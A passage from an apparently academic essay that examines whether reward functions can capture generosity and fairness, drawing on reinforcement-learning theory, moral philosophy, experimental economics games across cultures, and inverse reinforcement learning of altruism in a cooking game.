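A reward can express equal treatment of the two strangers if the state also records what the agent did with the first. The reward is then one point for giving to the second stranger after a gift, one point for refusing after a refusal, and zero otherwise. With γ at 0.9, both equal policies earn 0.9 and both unequal policies earn zero. Adding the promise to the state solves that example too.

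Each addition to the record of the past makes the state larger. After twenty strangers, there are more than a million possible records of who received something, and a rule that depended on the full record would need an entry for each one. An agent can hardly learn from a reward that may differ for every possible history, which is partly why Abel and colleagues restrict their study to Markov rewards.

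In principle, though, the state could hold the entire history. Bowling and colleagues point out that the fifth condition then becomes unnecessary. If the preferences meet the other four, there is a number *u* for how good each history is, and the reward for a new step can simply be the change it makes:

reward = u(history with the new step) − u(history without it)

Without discounting, these differences add up to the value of the whole history.

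A reward that depends on the agent's whole history can make almost any behaviour the best available. The designer works out what a saint would do after each possible history and gives a point for doing it. The same method works for a miser, or for an agent that gives only to people whose names begin with M. Silver and colleagues grant that a reward chosen for the purpose can induce any behaviour. Behaviour that has to be random is an exception, because the expected return from choosing at random is an average of the options' returns, which can't exceed the largest of them. But if the agent decides by tossing a real coin, the toss becomes part of the history and the reward can depend on it.

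Some reward would produce generous behaviour, but this proves very little about generosity, because some reward would also produce stinginess. Skalse and Abate (2024) note in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that whether a suitable reward exists is a trivial question when the task is a single policy that always does the same thing in the same state. This holds even if the reward can't depend on what happened earlier. The designer gives the agent a point whenever it does what that policy would do. To write such a reward for generosity, the designer must already know what a generous agent would do in every state.

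Moral philosophers have had much the same argument about consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best outcome. In "Structures of Normative Theories" (1993), James Dreier argued that any plausible moral theory can be put in this form, or "consequentialised", if its outcomes include everything the theory cares about. For example, some theories forbid you to lie even to stop five other people from lying. Ranking outcomes by the total number of lies would favour lying, so each person needs their own ranking, in which their own lie is worse than five lies by others. Reward functions can express this easily, because each belongs to one agent. If the agent's own lie scores −10 and anyone else's scores −1, lying gives a total of −10 and refusing to lie gives −5.

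Campbell Brown objected in "Consequentialize This" (2011) that if every theory counts as consequentialist, the word has no content. Brown requires, among other things, that everyone rank outcomes in the same way, which excludes the theory about lying. Brown's conditions also exclude theories with real moral dilemmas, in which everything a person can do is wrong. An agent with a reward function cannot face such a dilemma. Even if its only two options have rewards of −8 and −9, an agent that chooses −8 has done nothing wrong by the standard of the reward.

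Dreier and Brown are both right under the definitions they use. Nearly every theory fits this form if outcomes can be described freely enough, just as nearly every behaviour has a reward if the state can contain anything. But fitting a theory into this form doesn't explain it. The reward function that handles the case of the two strangers gives reward for equal treatment, and nobody could have written it without first having the idea that equal treatment matters.

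### Several goals, risk and what could have happened

Skalse and Abate count a reward as expressing a task only if it ranks all policies correctly. They require this because an agent in a complicated world seldom finds the best policy and is likely to end up with a mediocre one. They examine three kinds of task and find that Markov rewards can express very few tasks of each kind.

Skalse and Abate start with tasks that have several objectives. Suppose an agent has one meal a day to give to either Ann or Ben, and its goal is to maximize the number of meals received by whichever of them gets fewer. Over two days it should feed each of them once. If the reward is one point for each of Ann's meals and *w* points for each of Ben's, the agent always feeds Ann when *w* is below 1 and always feeds Ben when *w* is above 1. When *w* is exactly 1, every split earns the same reward, so the agent has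 no reason to feed each of them once. Skalse and Abate prove that if a single Markov reward can express a combination of objectives, then a weighted sum of those objectives can express it too, so no other Markov reward would work here either. The result resembles a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 about adding up the welfare of different people.

The theorem also rules out strict priorities, such as paying debts first and being generous only with what remains. However much weight the designer puts on debts, a large enough gift outweighs a small enough chance of leaving one unpaid. If the agent has only a few policies to choose from, though, a very large weight may still rank them correctly.

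Caution about risk is similarly hard to express. Suppose one plan is sure to feed five people, and another feeds eleven with probability one half and otherwise nobody. The risky plan feeds 5.5 people on average, so an agent that gets one point per person prefers it. Economists usually represent caution with a curve that flattens out, such as a square root, which gives the safe plan a score of √5, or about 2.24, and the risky one half of √11, or about 1.66. But under a square root the first person fed adds 1 to the total and the second only 0.41, even though the agent may have done the same thing in the same state both times. Skalse and Abate prove that no Markov reward can reproduce such a curve across all possible histories, at least when γ is 0.5 or more, as it nearly always is in practice.

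Keeping a running total in the state solves this problem, but it does not help with every kind of caution. In a puzzle by the economist Maurice Allais, many people prefer a guaranteed million dollars to a gamble with a 10% chance of five million, an 89% chance of one million and a 1% chance of nothing. The same people prefer a 10% chance of five million to an 11% chance of one million. Replacing an 89% chance of one million with an 89% chance of nothing in both of the first two options gives the second pair. These preferences therefore break independence, and no reward on money can express them, however much memory the state includes.

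Skalse and Abate call their third kind of task modal, meaning that it concerns what could have happened. Their example is the instruction that an agent should always be able to return to where it started, whether or not it ever does. Generosity is partly modal, because people care whether the giver had to give. A man who hands over four units at gunpoint may make the same movements as one who gives them freely. For any one environment, the designer could list the states in which the giver was free to refuse and write an ordinary reward that refers to the list. But the list would be wrong in a new environment. Skalse and Abate prove that no ordinary reward expresses a modal task in every environment, unless the task does not actually depend on what is possible.

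One of Abel and colleagues' examples suggests a related limit. Two policies that differ only in a state the agent never reaches earn the same reward, so no reward function can rank one above the other. Bowling and colleagues exclude such preferences by assumption, since the two policies produce the same history. Yet of two people who have never met a beggar, one who would share a meal with a beggar is more generous than one who would kick him. Miller's requirement that a generous person be generous even towards strangers and enemies partly concerns situations that may never arise.

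Machines may still be able to learn these tasks. Skalse and Abate list methods for learning tasks with several objectives, tasks that involve risk, and some modal tasks. These methods don't rely on the sum of a single Markov reward.

### One number or several

Silver and colleagues see no need for special methods for multiple objectives, because a single number can represent a weighted combination of objectives and a general solution will cover the special cases. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) reply in *Scalar reward is not enough* that scalar reward is itself the special case, because a vector reward is a list with one number for each objective and a scalar reward is a list with only one number. In *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*, a later post about artificial general intelligence, Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley recall that Sutton told them after a talk in 2015 that "there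 is no such thing as a multiobjective problem".

The strongest technical point is that maximizing a weighted sum can never select some compromises. Suppose an agent can give ten units of food to one hungry person, give ten to another, or split the food so that each gets four and two are wasted. Let the weights on the two people be *v* and *w*. For the split to win, 4v + 4w must be larger than both 10v and 10w. Adding the two inequalities gives 8(v + w) > 10(v + w), which is impossible if both people's food counts for something. A designer could reward the agent directly for splitting the food, but would first have to work out the right compromise by hand.

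Vamplew and colleagues also distinguish two things a designer might want when chance is involved. Suppose an agent tosses a coin each day to decide whether Ann or Ben eats. Over two days, each can expect one meal on average, the same as if they took turns, but half the time one of them gets both meals and the other gets none. The worse-off person therefore averages half a meal with the coin, compared with one meal when they take turns. A designer who cares about each person's expected meals will rate the two policies equally, while one who cares about the actual outcome will prefer turns. An agent with a separate number for each person can pursue either aim, but an agent that receives only a ready-made single number can pursue only the aim about actual outcomes.

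A reader of the post asked what anyone gains by splitting a reward into several channels. The reply was that a single number covering everything people care about is hard to write, that an agent may never learn the best compromise from it, and that the agent cannot adapt quickly when people's priorities change. An agent that has learned about Ann's meals and Ben's meals separately can switch to a new balance between them almost at once, and can report what it gave up. These are real advantages, and some researchers have trained agents on several moral rewards at once.

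Somebody still has to decide the trade-off by writing the utility function that Vamplew and colleagues' agent uses to turn the vector into a choice. If that function gives Ann's meals twice the weight of Ben's, Ben is no better off for having a separate entry. The dispute with Silver and colleagues is therefore partly about whether the entries are combined into one number before or after the agent receives the reward. Combining them afterwards lets people inspect and revise the designer's choice.

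### Values without a common ranking

Some philosophers deny that different values can always be combined into one number. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) draws on the philosopher Ruth Chang's work on incomparable values. Happiness and justice may be incomparable, and it is hard to find a common unit for a walk on the beach and a breakfast. The completeness axiom requires that every pair of options can be ranked, so anyone who writes a reward function for such goals has to reject incomparability.

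Being unable to compare two options is different from finding them equally good. Suppose an agent cannot decide whether to give its ten units to a hungry stranger or use them to repay a debt. If the options were equally good, an eleventh unit for the stranger would make giving better. But people in real moral conflicts often remain undecided after such a small improvement. A reward function cannot represent this indecision, because if both options score 7 and the eleventh unit adds 0.1, giving scores higher.

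An agent that has no ranking of two options still has to do something, and a reward can be found to match whatever it does. But an agent that knew it had no ranking might ask someone before acting, or keep both options open for longer. Abel and colleagues do not want to abandon rewards for this reason, but they recommend knowing what one gives up by using them and staying open to other ways of describing goals.

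Eckersley's *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* draws a more radical conclusion from population ethics, which compares outcomes that contain different people. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius proved that every complete ranking of populations has at least one of six consequences that most people find unacceptable. For example, a ranking may imply that for any very happy population, a much larger one whose members have lives barely worth living would be better. Another may imply that adding a few horribly tortured people is sometimes better than adding many people who are almost as happy as everyone else. The proof constructs a circle of populations in which each step looks compelling and the last population has to be better than the first.

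Eckersley argues that learning the ranking from people does not help, because the theorem applies to any complete ranking, whatever its source. Some philosophers accept one of the six consequences, but Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to build any of them into a system that makes decisions about people's lives while there is so little agreement about which to accept. He thinks such a system should leave some comparisons undecided.

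The system has to leave at least two comparisons in the circle undecided, because if it left only one, the others would form a chain that decided it. Alternatively, the system could assign probabilities to the comparisons. In the example of the three gifts, the judge prefers the coat to the afternoon, the afternoon to the meal and the meal to the coat. Any consistent ranking gets at least one of these wrong, so the three probabilities of error add up to at least 1, and at least one of them must be a third or more. In a circle of *n* + 1 comparisons, at least one must have an error probability of 1/(*n* + 1) or more.

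Despite these results, one can still write a reward for the ten-unit scene, where the same two people exist whatever the agent does. The results show that no complete ranking can satisfy all the convictions in certain moral sets, whether a person or a machine holds them. Leaving some comparisons open avoids the inconsistency, but the agent still needs a rule for acting when it cannot rank its options. Eckersley suggests asking a human, choosing at random, searching for a clearly better option or doing nothing, which in the ten-unit scene means keeping the food. He admits that none of these is ideal.

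## Generosity as a formula in money-sharing games

A reward function can exist for the ten-unit scene even if nobody knows which one matches how people behave. Experimental economists have tried to find out with games that use money instead of food. Each game has only two people and one or two choices, so researchers can work out the formulas by hand and compare them with thousands of real decisions.

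### Two games

In the dictator game, an experimenter gives one person a sum of money, and that person decides how much to pass to a stranger, who has no say in the split. In the ultimatum game, the stranger can refuse the offer, and then neither player gets anything. Experimenters usually keep the players anonymous and let them play only once, so nobody can repay a gift or tell others who gave it.

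A player who cares only about money gives nothing in the dictator game. As a responder in the ultimatum game, the same player accepts any positive offer, because any money is better than none, and a proposer who knows this offers as little as possible. People rarely play this way. *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (Fehr and Schmidt, 1999) collects ultimatum experiments from several countries, in which 71% of offers were between 40% and 50% of the sum and fewer than 4% were below 20%. Responders often refused low offers even when refusing was expensive. In one Indonesian experiment, the sum was worth three months' income, and most offers were still at least 40%.

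Dictators give less than proposers in the ultimatum game. *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games* (List, 2007) reports that usually more than 60% of dictators pass on something and that the average gift is about 20% of the money. Because a dictator's gift can't be refused, the gap between the two games suggests that much of what looks like generosity in the ultimatum game is caution. A proposer who offers four units out of ten may be kind or may fear a refusal.

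### A price on inequality

Fehr and Schmidt proposed that some people dislike unequal outcomes, and dislike them more when they are the ones who have less. If *x* is a player's own payoff and *y* is the other player's, the player's utility is

U = x − α × max(y − x, 0) − β × max(x − y, 0)

Each "max" term equals the gap between the players if the gap is in that term's direction, and zero otherwise. So the formula subtracts α for each unit the player is behind and β for each unit the player is ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is at least 0, less than 1 and no larger than α.

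A dictator with ten units starts ten units ahead. Every unit given away costs the dictator one unit and narrows the gap by two, so giving is worthwhile only if 2β is more than 1.

| Units given | Units kept | Gap | U if β = 0.4 | U if β = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 6.0 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 8 | 6 | 5.6 | 4.4 |
| 4 | 6 | 2 | 5.2 | 4.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

A dictator with β below one half keeps everything, and one with β above one half splits the money equally. At exactly one half, the dictator has no preference between the two.

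This formula is closely related to the earlier one, in which *w* is the weight on the other person's food. For a player who is ahead, U is (1 − β)x + βy. When β is 0.6, that is 0.4x + 0.6y, which ranks divisions in the same order as the earlier formula when *w* is 1.5. The earlier agent gave away all ten units and went hungry, but Fehr and Schmidt's agent stops at five because the weight on the other person's payoff turns negative once that person is ahead.

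The negative weight also explains why responders refuse low offers. For a responder with α of 1, accepting an offer of three units gives 3 − (7 − 3) = −1 and refusing gives 0, so the responder refuses. Accepting an offer of four gives 4 − (6 − 4) = 2, so the responder accepts. This responder refuses any offer below ten thirds, or about 3.33 units.

To fit the ultimatum data, Fehr and Schmidt assumed that 30% of responders accept anything, 30% insist on at least 2.5 of the 10 units, 30% on at least 3.33, and 10% on at least 4.44. A completely selfish proposer facing these responders does best by offering a third of the money. Nine responders in ten accept that offer, so the proposer gets 0.9 × 6.67 = 6 units on average, compared with 4.5 from offering 2.5 units and 5.56 from offering 4.44.

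The formula also fits results from a different game. In 1991, Alvin Roth and colleagues ran a market in which nine people made offers to one responder, who could accept only the highest. In all four countries where they ran it, the responder was getting almost all the money within five or six rounds. Fehr and Schmidt's formula predicts this whatever values its constants have. No single proposer can prevent an unequal outcome, so even one who hates inequality would rather outbid the others than lose.

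The formula does much worse at predicting behavior in the dictator game, the simplest of these games and the closest to giving. To fit the ultimatum offers, Fehr and Schmidt assumed that 40% of people have a β of 0.6 and everyone else has a β of 0.25 or less. With those values, the formula predicts that dictators will either keep everything or split equally.

| Dictators | Gave nothing | Gave less than half | Gave half |
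|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted from the ultimatum constants | 60% | 0% | 40% |
| Forsythe and colleagues (1994) | about 20% | 60% | about 20% |
| Andreoni and Miller (1995) | about 40% | 20% | about 40% |

Fehr and Schmidt concede that these data clearly refute the prediction. They suggest replacing the straight line with a curve, so that a large advantage bothers people more per unit than a small one. For example, if the formula subtracts one eighth of the square of the gap from what the dictator keeps, the best gift is four units, which gives 6 − 4/8 = 5.5. Keeping everything gives −2.5, and an equal split gives 5.

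The curved version of the formula explains middling gifts, but no version explains people who give away more than half. Christoph Engel's "Dictator Games: A Meta Study" (2011) pooled more than a hundred papers and found that about 5% of dictators gave everything. Anyone writing a reward for generosity would presumably want to include even this small minority.

Fehr and Schmidt also suggested a harder test, in which the same people play several games to see whether one pair of constants fits each person in all of them. Mariana Blanco, Dirk Engelmann and Hans-Theo Normann did this in "A Within-Subject Analysis of Other-Regarding Preferences" (2011). The formula predicted the group's overall behaviour fairly well but individual behaviour less well, so it may be a decent summary of how a group behaves without being any member's reward function.

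### The same gift from different formulas

Other formulas predict many of the same gifts. James Andreoni argued in "Impure Altruism and Donations to Public Goods" (1990) that people care partly about what a gift achieves and partly about the "warm glow" of having given it. A simple formula with only the warm glow in it is

U = units kept + 4 × √(units given)

The best gift is again four units, which gives 6 + 8 = 14. An economist would therefore see this dictator and the one with the curved dislike of inequality give the same amount.

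If a passer-by has already given the hungry person four units, the dictator who dislikes inequality faces a smaller gap and now gives only two. The warm-glow dictator still gives four, because that formula doesn't include how much the other person has. Neither motive is quite what Miller meant by concern for the people helped, since the first dictator wants to be less far ahead and the second enjoys giving.

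Heidi Crumpler and Philip Grossman isolated the warm glow in an experiment published in 2008. They set aside a fixed sum for a charity and told participants that every dollar they donated would reduce the experimenters' own payment to the charity by a dollar, so the charity would receive the same amount whatever they did. About 57% of participants still donated, and the average donation was a fifth of the money they had. A wish to help the charity cannot explain the donations of anyone who understood the rules, though some participants may have donated because they thought the experimenters expected it.

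Matthew Rabin's 1993 model assumes a different motive, which is that people want to be kind to those who mean well by them and to hurt those who mean them harm. *Why social preferences matter* stresses that this kind of reciprocity involves no hope of future gain. The patient agent, by contrast, fed its neighbour in return for later repayments.

Armin Falk, Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher tested the importance of intentions in "On the Nature of Fair Behavior" (2003). In every version of their ultimatum game, the proposer had ten units to divide and could keep eight and offer two. The versions differed only in the other division the proposer could have chosen.

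| The proposer's other option | Responders who refused the 8–2 split |
|---|---|
| Keep 5, offer 5 | 44% |
| Keep 2, offer 8 | 27% |
| None, since both options were 8–2 | 18% |
| Keep 10, offer 0 | 9% |

Under Fehr and Schmidt's formula, a responder refuses two units if α is above one third and accepts otherwise, so the four percentages should be the same, but they differ by a factor of five. Two units seem stingy from someone who could have offered five, and rather decent from someone whose only alternative was to offer nothing. But 18% refused even when the proposer had no real choice and so could not have meant anything by the offer, apparently because they objected to the outcome itself.

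Fehr and Schmidt agree that intentions matter. They left intentions out of their formula because Rabin's approach needs a harder kind of game theory, in which payoffs depend on what players believe about each other, and because Rabin had worked it out only for two players. A designer has the same practical reason to prefer the simpler formula, since a program can measure how many units each player has much more easily than what a player intended.

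### Dictators who may take

John List suspected that the standard dictator game pushes people to give, whereas all the formulas so far treat a gift as a sign that the giver wants to give. In ordinary life, people rarely send anonymous cash to strangers. In the game, an experimenter hands them free money and asks whether they would like to share it, and they can avoid looking completely selfish only by giving some away.

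List recruited students at the University of Maryland in 2005 and gave both players $5. The dictator received another $5 and could pass on any part of it. A second group of dictators had the same choices, plus the option to take $1 from the other player. A third group could take up to $5. A fourth group had the same choices as the third, but all the players had first earned the money by sorting mail for a charity for half an hour. No student took part in more than one version.

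| Version | Dictators | Gave something | Median gift | Mean gift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give only | 24 | 71% | $1.00 | $1.33 |
| Give, or take $1 | 46 | 35% | $0.00 | $0.33 |
| Give, or take up to $5 | 50 | 10% | −$4.50 | −$2.48 |
| The same, with earned money | 47 | 6% | $0.00 | −$1.00 |

Adding the option to take a single dollar halved the proportion of givers. A reward that depends only on the two final payoffs can hardly explain this. Under such a reward, a dictator who preferred giving $1 to giving nothing in the first version would still prefer it when taking is allowed, because the payoffs from those two choices haven't changed. The dictator would stop giving only to take money instead. Fehr and Schmidt's formula rules out that switch too, because someone who gives money away out of dislike for being ahead will not take money to get further ahead.

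List's averages imply that about ten of the 46 dictators took the dollar and about twenty, or over 40%, neither gave nor took, compared with 29% in the version without taking. If the reward depended only on payoffs, that proportion should not have risen. With groups this small, chance could explain the rise, but it is much less likely to explain the fall in giving from 71% to 35% and then to 10%.

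Nicholas Bardsley had found the same pattern slightly earlier, in work published as "Dictator Game Giving: Altruism or Artefact?" (2008). In the version closest to List's, dictators could give up to seven units or take up to two, and the option to take made them less willing to give.

List's explanation is that the options change which norm applies. Giving nothing is the most selfish choice in the standard game but a fairly restrained one when taking is allowed, so a dictator who could have taken money can give nothing and still feel decent. The fourth group shows that the options aren't the only influence. Its members could take as much as the third group and end up with the same payoffs, but 66% of them neither gave nor took. They seem to have thought it wrong to take money that somebody had worked for.

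Defenders of warm glow could reply that people count leaving a stranger's money alone as a kind of gift and get their glow from that. Later experiments tested this by changing how much a dictator had to take to reach the same final division. Recipients ended up with more when the dictator had to take more to reach it, which suggests that taking feels worse than giving feels good. If so, a formula would need separate terms for giving and taking.

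Many dictators in List's games left money that they could have taken from a stranger they would never meet, so these results don't show that people are selfish. Fehr and Charness (2025), in *Social Preferences*, conclude from a large review that most people have social preferences of some sort and only a minority are purely self-interested. That fits with List's results if those preferences concern more than how much money each person ends up with.

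A designer can still write a reward that reproduces List's table by including the available options and the origin of the money in the state. The formula then needs one penalty for taking earned money, another for taking a windfall, and a third for choosing the meanest option available. In setting these penalties, the designer is writing down the norms of property and politeness that students in Maryland happened to share.

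### Fifteen small-scale societies

Most of the people in these experiments were students in industrial countries. Joseph Henrich and colleagues ran the ultimatum game in fifteen small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers, and reported the results in "In Search of Homo Economicus" (2001) and more fully in "'Economic Man' in Cross-Cultural Perspective" (2005). Players divided a sum worth roughly a day's wages or more with an anonymous partner from their own community.

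People did not behave like the purely selfish player of the textbooks in any of the fifteen societies, but their behavior varied far more than that of students. Average offers ranged from 26% among the Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon to 58% in Lamalera, an Indonesian whaling village. Machiguenga responders also accepted low offers, refusing just one of the ten that were below a fifth.

Among the Au and the Gnau of Papua New Guinea, some proposers offered more than half the money, and responders often refused these offers as well as low ones. Henrich and colleagues attribute this to local gift-giving customs. Accepting a gift there, even an unrequested one, creates a duty to repay it when the giver chooses, and accepting a large gift lowers the receiver's status. A generous offer may therefore be unwelcome, like the lift home in Stout's example.

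In the first report, offers were higher in groups where people bought and sold more in markets, and where they gained more by working with people outside their families. These two features accounted for about two thirds of the variation between groups. In Lamalera a large crew has to hunt a whale together and divide it by detailed rules, whereas Machiguenga families do most of their work alone. Individual differences such as age, sex and wealth did not consistently predict what people offered. Players also seemed to recognise the games from ordinary life. When the Orma of Kenya played a related game in which people contribute to a common pot, they named it after *harambee*, their custom of collecting money for projects such as schools.

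The first study used fieldworkers' judgement to rank societies by how much they used markets. Henrich and colleagues' second project, published in *Science* in 2010, used a firmer measure, the share of a household's calories that it buys. They again found higher offers in societies with more market exchange, and this time larger gifts in the dictator game too, so fear of refusal cannot be the whole explanation. People who belonged to a world religion also tended to give more.

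Shakti Lamba and Ruth Mace doubted that such differences reflect culture. "The Evolution of Fairness" (2013) reports ultimatum games in 21 villages of a single people, the Pahari Korwa of central India. If offers follow the norms of an ethnic group, villages in the same group should resemble each other, and the offers people make should match what others in their village will accept. Lamba and Mace found neither pattern. They suggest that researchers can mistake the effects of villages' different circumstances for cultural norms. Their results make it hard to justify assigning one set of constants to each people, but do not rule out norms specific to a village or a family.

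### Constants, formula or situation

Fehr and Schmidt's formula can describe the Machiguenga if its constants are changed. A responder who accepts 1.5 units out of ten must have an α below about 0.21, because 1.5 − 7α has to be positive. If nearly all responders have an α this low, a proposer with a low β can safely offer very little.

No permitted constants make the formula predict the refusals of generous offers among the Au and the Gnau. A responder who accepts seven units out of ten gets 7 − 4β, which is at least 3 for any β up to 1, while refusing gives 0. The responder would refuse only if β exceeded 1.75. Someone with so high a β would destroy their own money just to be less far ahead of a neighbour, and nothing in the reports suggests that the Au do this. The formula also cannot explain the average offer in Lamalera, which was more than half, because offering more than half never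 maximises the proposer's reward. Refusals of generous offers also occur outside New Guinea. Donna Bahry and Rick Wilson found many in two Russian republics in 2006.

So in some places culture changes the formula, unless it changes how people understand the situation. Suppose a player expects that accepting seven units means repaying eight next year. With a discount factor of 0.9, accepting is worth 7 − 0.9 × 8 = −0.2, so even a purely selfish player refuses. The reward is still only the player's own payoff, but the expected consequences differ from those in Maryland.

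The games were anonymous, so no partner could collect a debt, and a real debt can't explain why people refused large gifts. More plausibly, years of village life have taught them to expect trouble from such gifts, and they bring this expectation into the game. In reinforcement learning terms, their value function differs, but their reward function may not. Data from a single anonymous game can't distinguish this from a real dislike of large gifts. To find out, researchers would have to see whether people still refused after playing often enough to learn that no debt followed.

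If the Gnau simply dislike large gifts, an agent meant to be generous to them should make small ones. If they fear the debt that comes with large gifts, the agent could make a larger gift and find a convincing way to cancel the obligation.

### Learning fair dealing from a game

The philosopher Julia Haas proposed in "Moral Gridworlds" (2020) that an artificial agent could learn fairness from the ultimatum game without anyone writing out a full formula for fairness. In Haas's example, the agent plays the game in a gridworld, a small artificial environment of square cells where it can act or move to a neighbouring cell. It learns to trade off profit against fair dealing, with human play as the benchmark. *Adaptive reinforcement learning of multi-agent ethically-aligned behaviours* (2023) quotes Haas's aim of training an agent "to attribute subjective rewards and values to certain 'moral' actions".

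Haas's paper is a theoretical proposal. Other researchers have since trained agents on the same game, and some of those agents learned to make fair offers from a reward that does not include fairness. In *Decoding fairness* (2024), two agents learn by playing each other repeatedly, and each agent's only reward is its own payoff. When both give weight to past experience and future rewards, the responder learns to turn down low offers, and the proposer then has to offer more. About 85% of play ends up at the fair split.

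Zhang, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of fairness in multi-objective reinforcement learning framework*, came closer to Haas's trade-off. Their agents learn one set of values for money and another for fairness, with a bonus whenever both players receive the same amount, and choose actions using a weighted sum of the two. The proposer can offer 30%, 50% or 80%. As the weight on fairness rises, proposers offer 50% almost every time. Responders are less predictable. At moderate weights, many lower the minimum they will accept, which Zhang and colleagues call forgiving.

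When only fairness is rewarded, responders are indifferent between all three minimums, including one that makes them refuse an equal split. A refusal leaves both players with nothing, and because their payoffs are equal, they get the same full fairness bonus as they would from an equal split.

Haas distinguishes between tracking fairness and explaining it. The ultimatum game seems to track fairness, because people's choices in it vary with how fair they think an offer is, but this does not mean that the game explains fairness. Haas argues that tracking is enough for the gridworld, since the agent needs only a benchmark of human behaviour to learn from. She also hopes that building such agents will help researchers study how fairness works. According to *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026), later work that Haas co-wrote separates morally acceptable outputs from the capacity to produce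 them for appropriate reasons, and warns that a model may imitate such outputs without having that capacity.

In *Doing the right thing for the right reason* (2023), Mao, Reinecke and colleagues, including Haas, propose a way to look for an agent's reasons in its behaviour. They increase what the agent must give up to act well and see whether it continues, since moral motivation should persist as the sacrifice grows. In principle, this could distinguish a giver who cares about the other person from one who gives only when the sacrifice is small.

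In *Cognitive Models as Simulators*, Nobandegani, Shultz and Rish (2022) trained proposers, whose only reward was their own share of the money, against a simulated human responder. Over 10,000 rounds the proposers settled on offering half, as a fair person would. When the researchers put the responder in a bad mood, which made it more likely to refuse, the offers rose to 60%. A good mood lowered them to 40%.

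## Altruism inferred from two cultural groups playing a cooking game

Fehr and Schmidt wrote a formula and then looked for constants that fitted how people play. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program does more of that work by searching for a reward function that would explain the behavior it observes. Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Culturally-attuned AI*, used this method to give artificial agents the degree of altruism they had measured in two groups of Americans. They think cultures differ too much for anyone to write a single moral code for AI, and that an agent could learn the values of its community, as a child does.

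### Passing onions

The game is a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two chefs work in separate halves of a kitchen and keep separate scores. Each puts three onions in a pot, collects the soup in a bowl and delivers it for ten points, as often as possible in 60 seconds. The chef on the left has onions close to the stove, while the chef on the right has to walk much farther for them. The left-hand chef can leave an onion on a bridge between the halves, which saves the other chef a walk but takes time the left-hand chef could have spent making soup.

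Oliveira and colleagues recruited 300 adults living in the United States, of whom 190 identified as White and 110 as Latino. Each unknowingly played three rounds with a program as their partner. In the first and third rounds, the participant had the easy side, and the program called for help whenever it passed the bridge empty-handed. In the second round, the participant had the hard side, and the program passed onions to a randomly chosen half of the participants but never to the rest.

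In the first round, Latino participants shared 0.24 onions per soup they delivered, or about one onion for every four soups. White participants shared 0.14, or about one for every seven. The difference was statistically significant, but people within each group differed far more than the groups did. The standard deviation, which measures how far individuals typically are from their group's average, was 0.28 for Latino participants and 0.21 for White participants, while the averages differed by only 0.10. Group membership accounts for about 4% of the variation in sharing, based on the published test statistic. *Culturally-Attuned Moral Machines* (Oliveira, Li and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, reports that race, gender, age and politics together explain only 8%.

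Men shared more than women, and the effect of gender was twice as large as the effect of cultural group. Women made up 78% of the White group and 52% of the Latino group, so gender may account for some of the raw difference between the groups. That difference was still significant after the researchers controlled for gender.

A minute of help from a stranger made people more generous. Participants whose partner had helped them in the second round roughly doubled their sharing in the third, while those whose partner had not helped shared about as much as before. After the first round, the difference between the cultural groups was no longer statistically significant, though it may not have disappeared.

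Participants received a flat fee, $2 on the main recruitment site, however many soups they delivered, so passing an onion meant giving up points but no money. The researchers acknowledge that this may have exaggerated the difference between the groups.

### From play to a reward function

Rawat and Rust (2026) say in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that inverse reinforcement learning helps when nobody knows what reward to write, as with scrambling an egg. The largest published application they know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to learn how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. It improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%.

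Oliveira and colleagues began with every stretch of first-round play in which a participant picked up an onion and carried it either to the bridge or to their own pot. Of these 2,958 stretches, 476 ended at the bridge. The researchers described each moment with 18 numbers covering the chef's position, the direction the chef was facing, and whether there was an onion on the bridge, in the pot, in the chef's hands or in the other chef's hands. A small neural network turned the 18 numbers into a single reward.

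At first the network's rewards are arbitrary. An agent learns to maximize those rewards, and the program compares how often the agent and the people ended up in each situation. It then adjusts the network to give more reward in situations that people visited more often than the agent did, and less in situations they visited less often. The agent trains on the new rewards, and the cycle repeats until the agent plays much as the people did.

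A simplified version with one choice shows how the numbers arise. Let *b* be the reward for putting an onion on the bridge and *c* the reward for putting it in the pot. Suppose the agent chooses partly at random but favours the larger reward:

P(bridge) = eᵇ / (eᵇ + eᶜ)

People used the bridge for 476 of 2,958 onions, or 16%. If *b* and *c* both start at zero, the agent uses the bridge half the time, a proportion 0.34 higher than people's. The program therefore lowers *b* by 0.34 and raises *c* by the same amount, and the agent's use of the bridge falls to about 34%. Further rounds bring it down to 16%, when *c* is 1.65 higher than *b*. The data determine only this difference, because rewards of 0 and 1.65 produce the same play as rewards of 10 and 11.65.

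The researchers trained one reward function on Latino participants' play and one on White participants' play. For comparison, they trained a third only on stretches that ended at the bridge and a fourth only on stretches that ended at the pot. They compared the four using a sharing ratio:

sharing ratio = average reward per step while sharing an onion / average reward per step while cooking with it

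The rewards are first scaled to a common range. A higher ratio means that the learned reward function favours sharing more strongly, though the ratio compares rewards, not numbers of onions. Even the function trained only on cooking had a ratio above zero, because both trips included things it rewarded, such as holding an onion. The function trained only on sharing had the highest ratio, followed by the Latino group's function, the White group's and the one trained only on cooking. Both groups' functions gave a high reward for onions in the pot, but the Latino group's gave more than the White group's for an onion on the bridge and for the other chef holding an onion.

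The 18 numbers limit what the program could learn about altruism. None of them records whether the other chef has called for help or has helped the player earlier. The learned reward therefore can't distinguish helping on request from helping unasked, or returning help from offering it first, even though being helped clearly affected the participants.

### New kitchens and a different game

Oliveira and colleagues next applied the learned rewards to six new kitchen layouts without further training. Sharing took fewer steps than cooking in three layouts, more in two, and about the same number in one. The function learned from the Latino group had the higher sharing ratio in all six. This is a modest test of transfer, because the onions, the bridge and the 18 numbers stayed the same. A function that gives more reward for an onion on the bridge will usually lead to more sharing wherever the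 bridge is.

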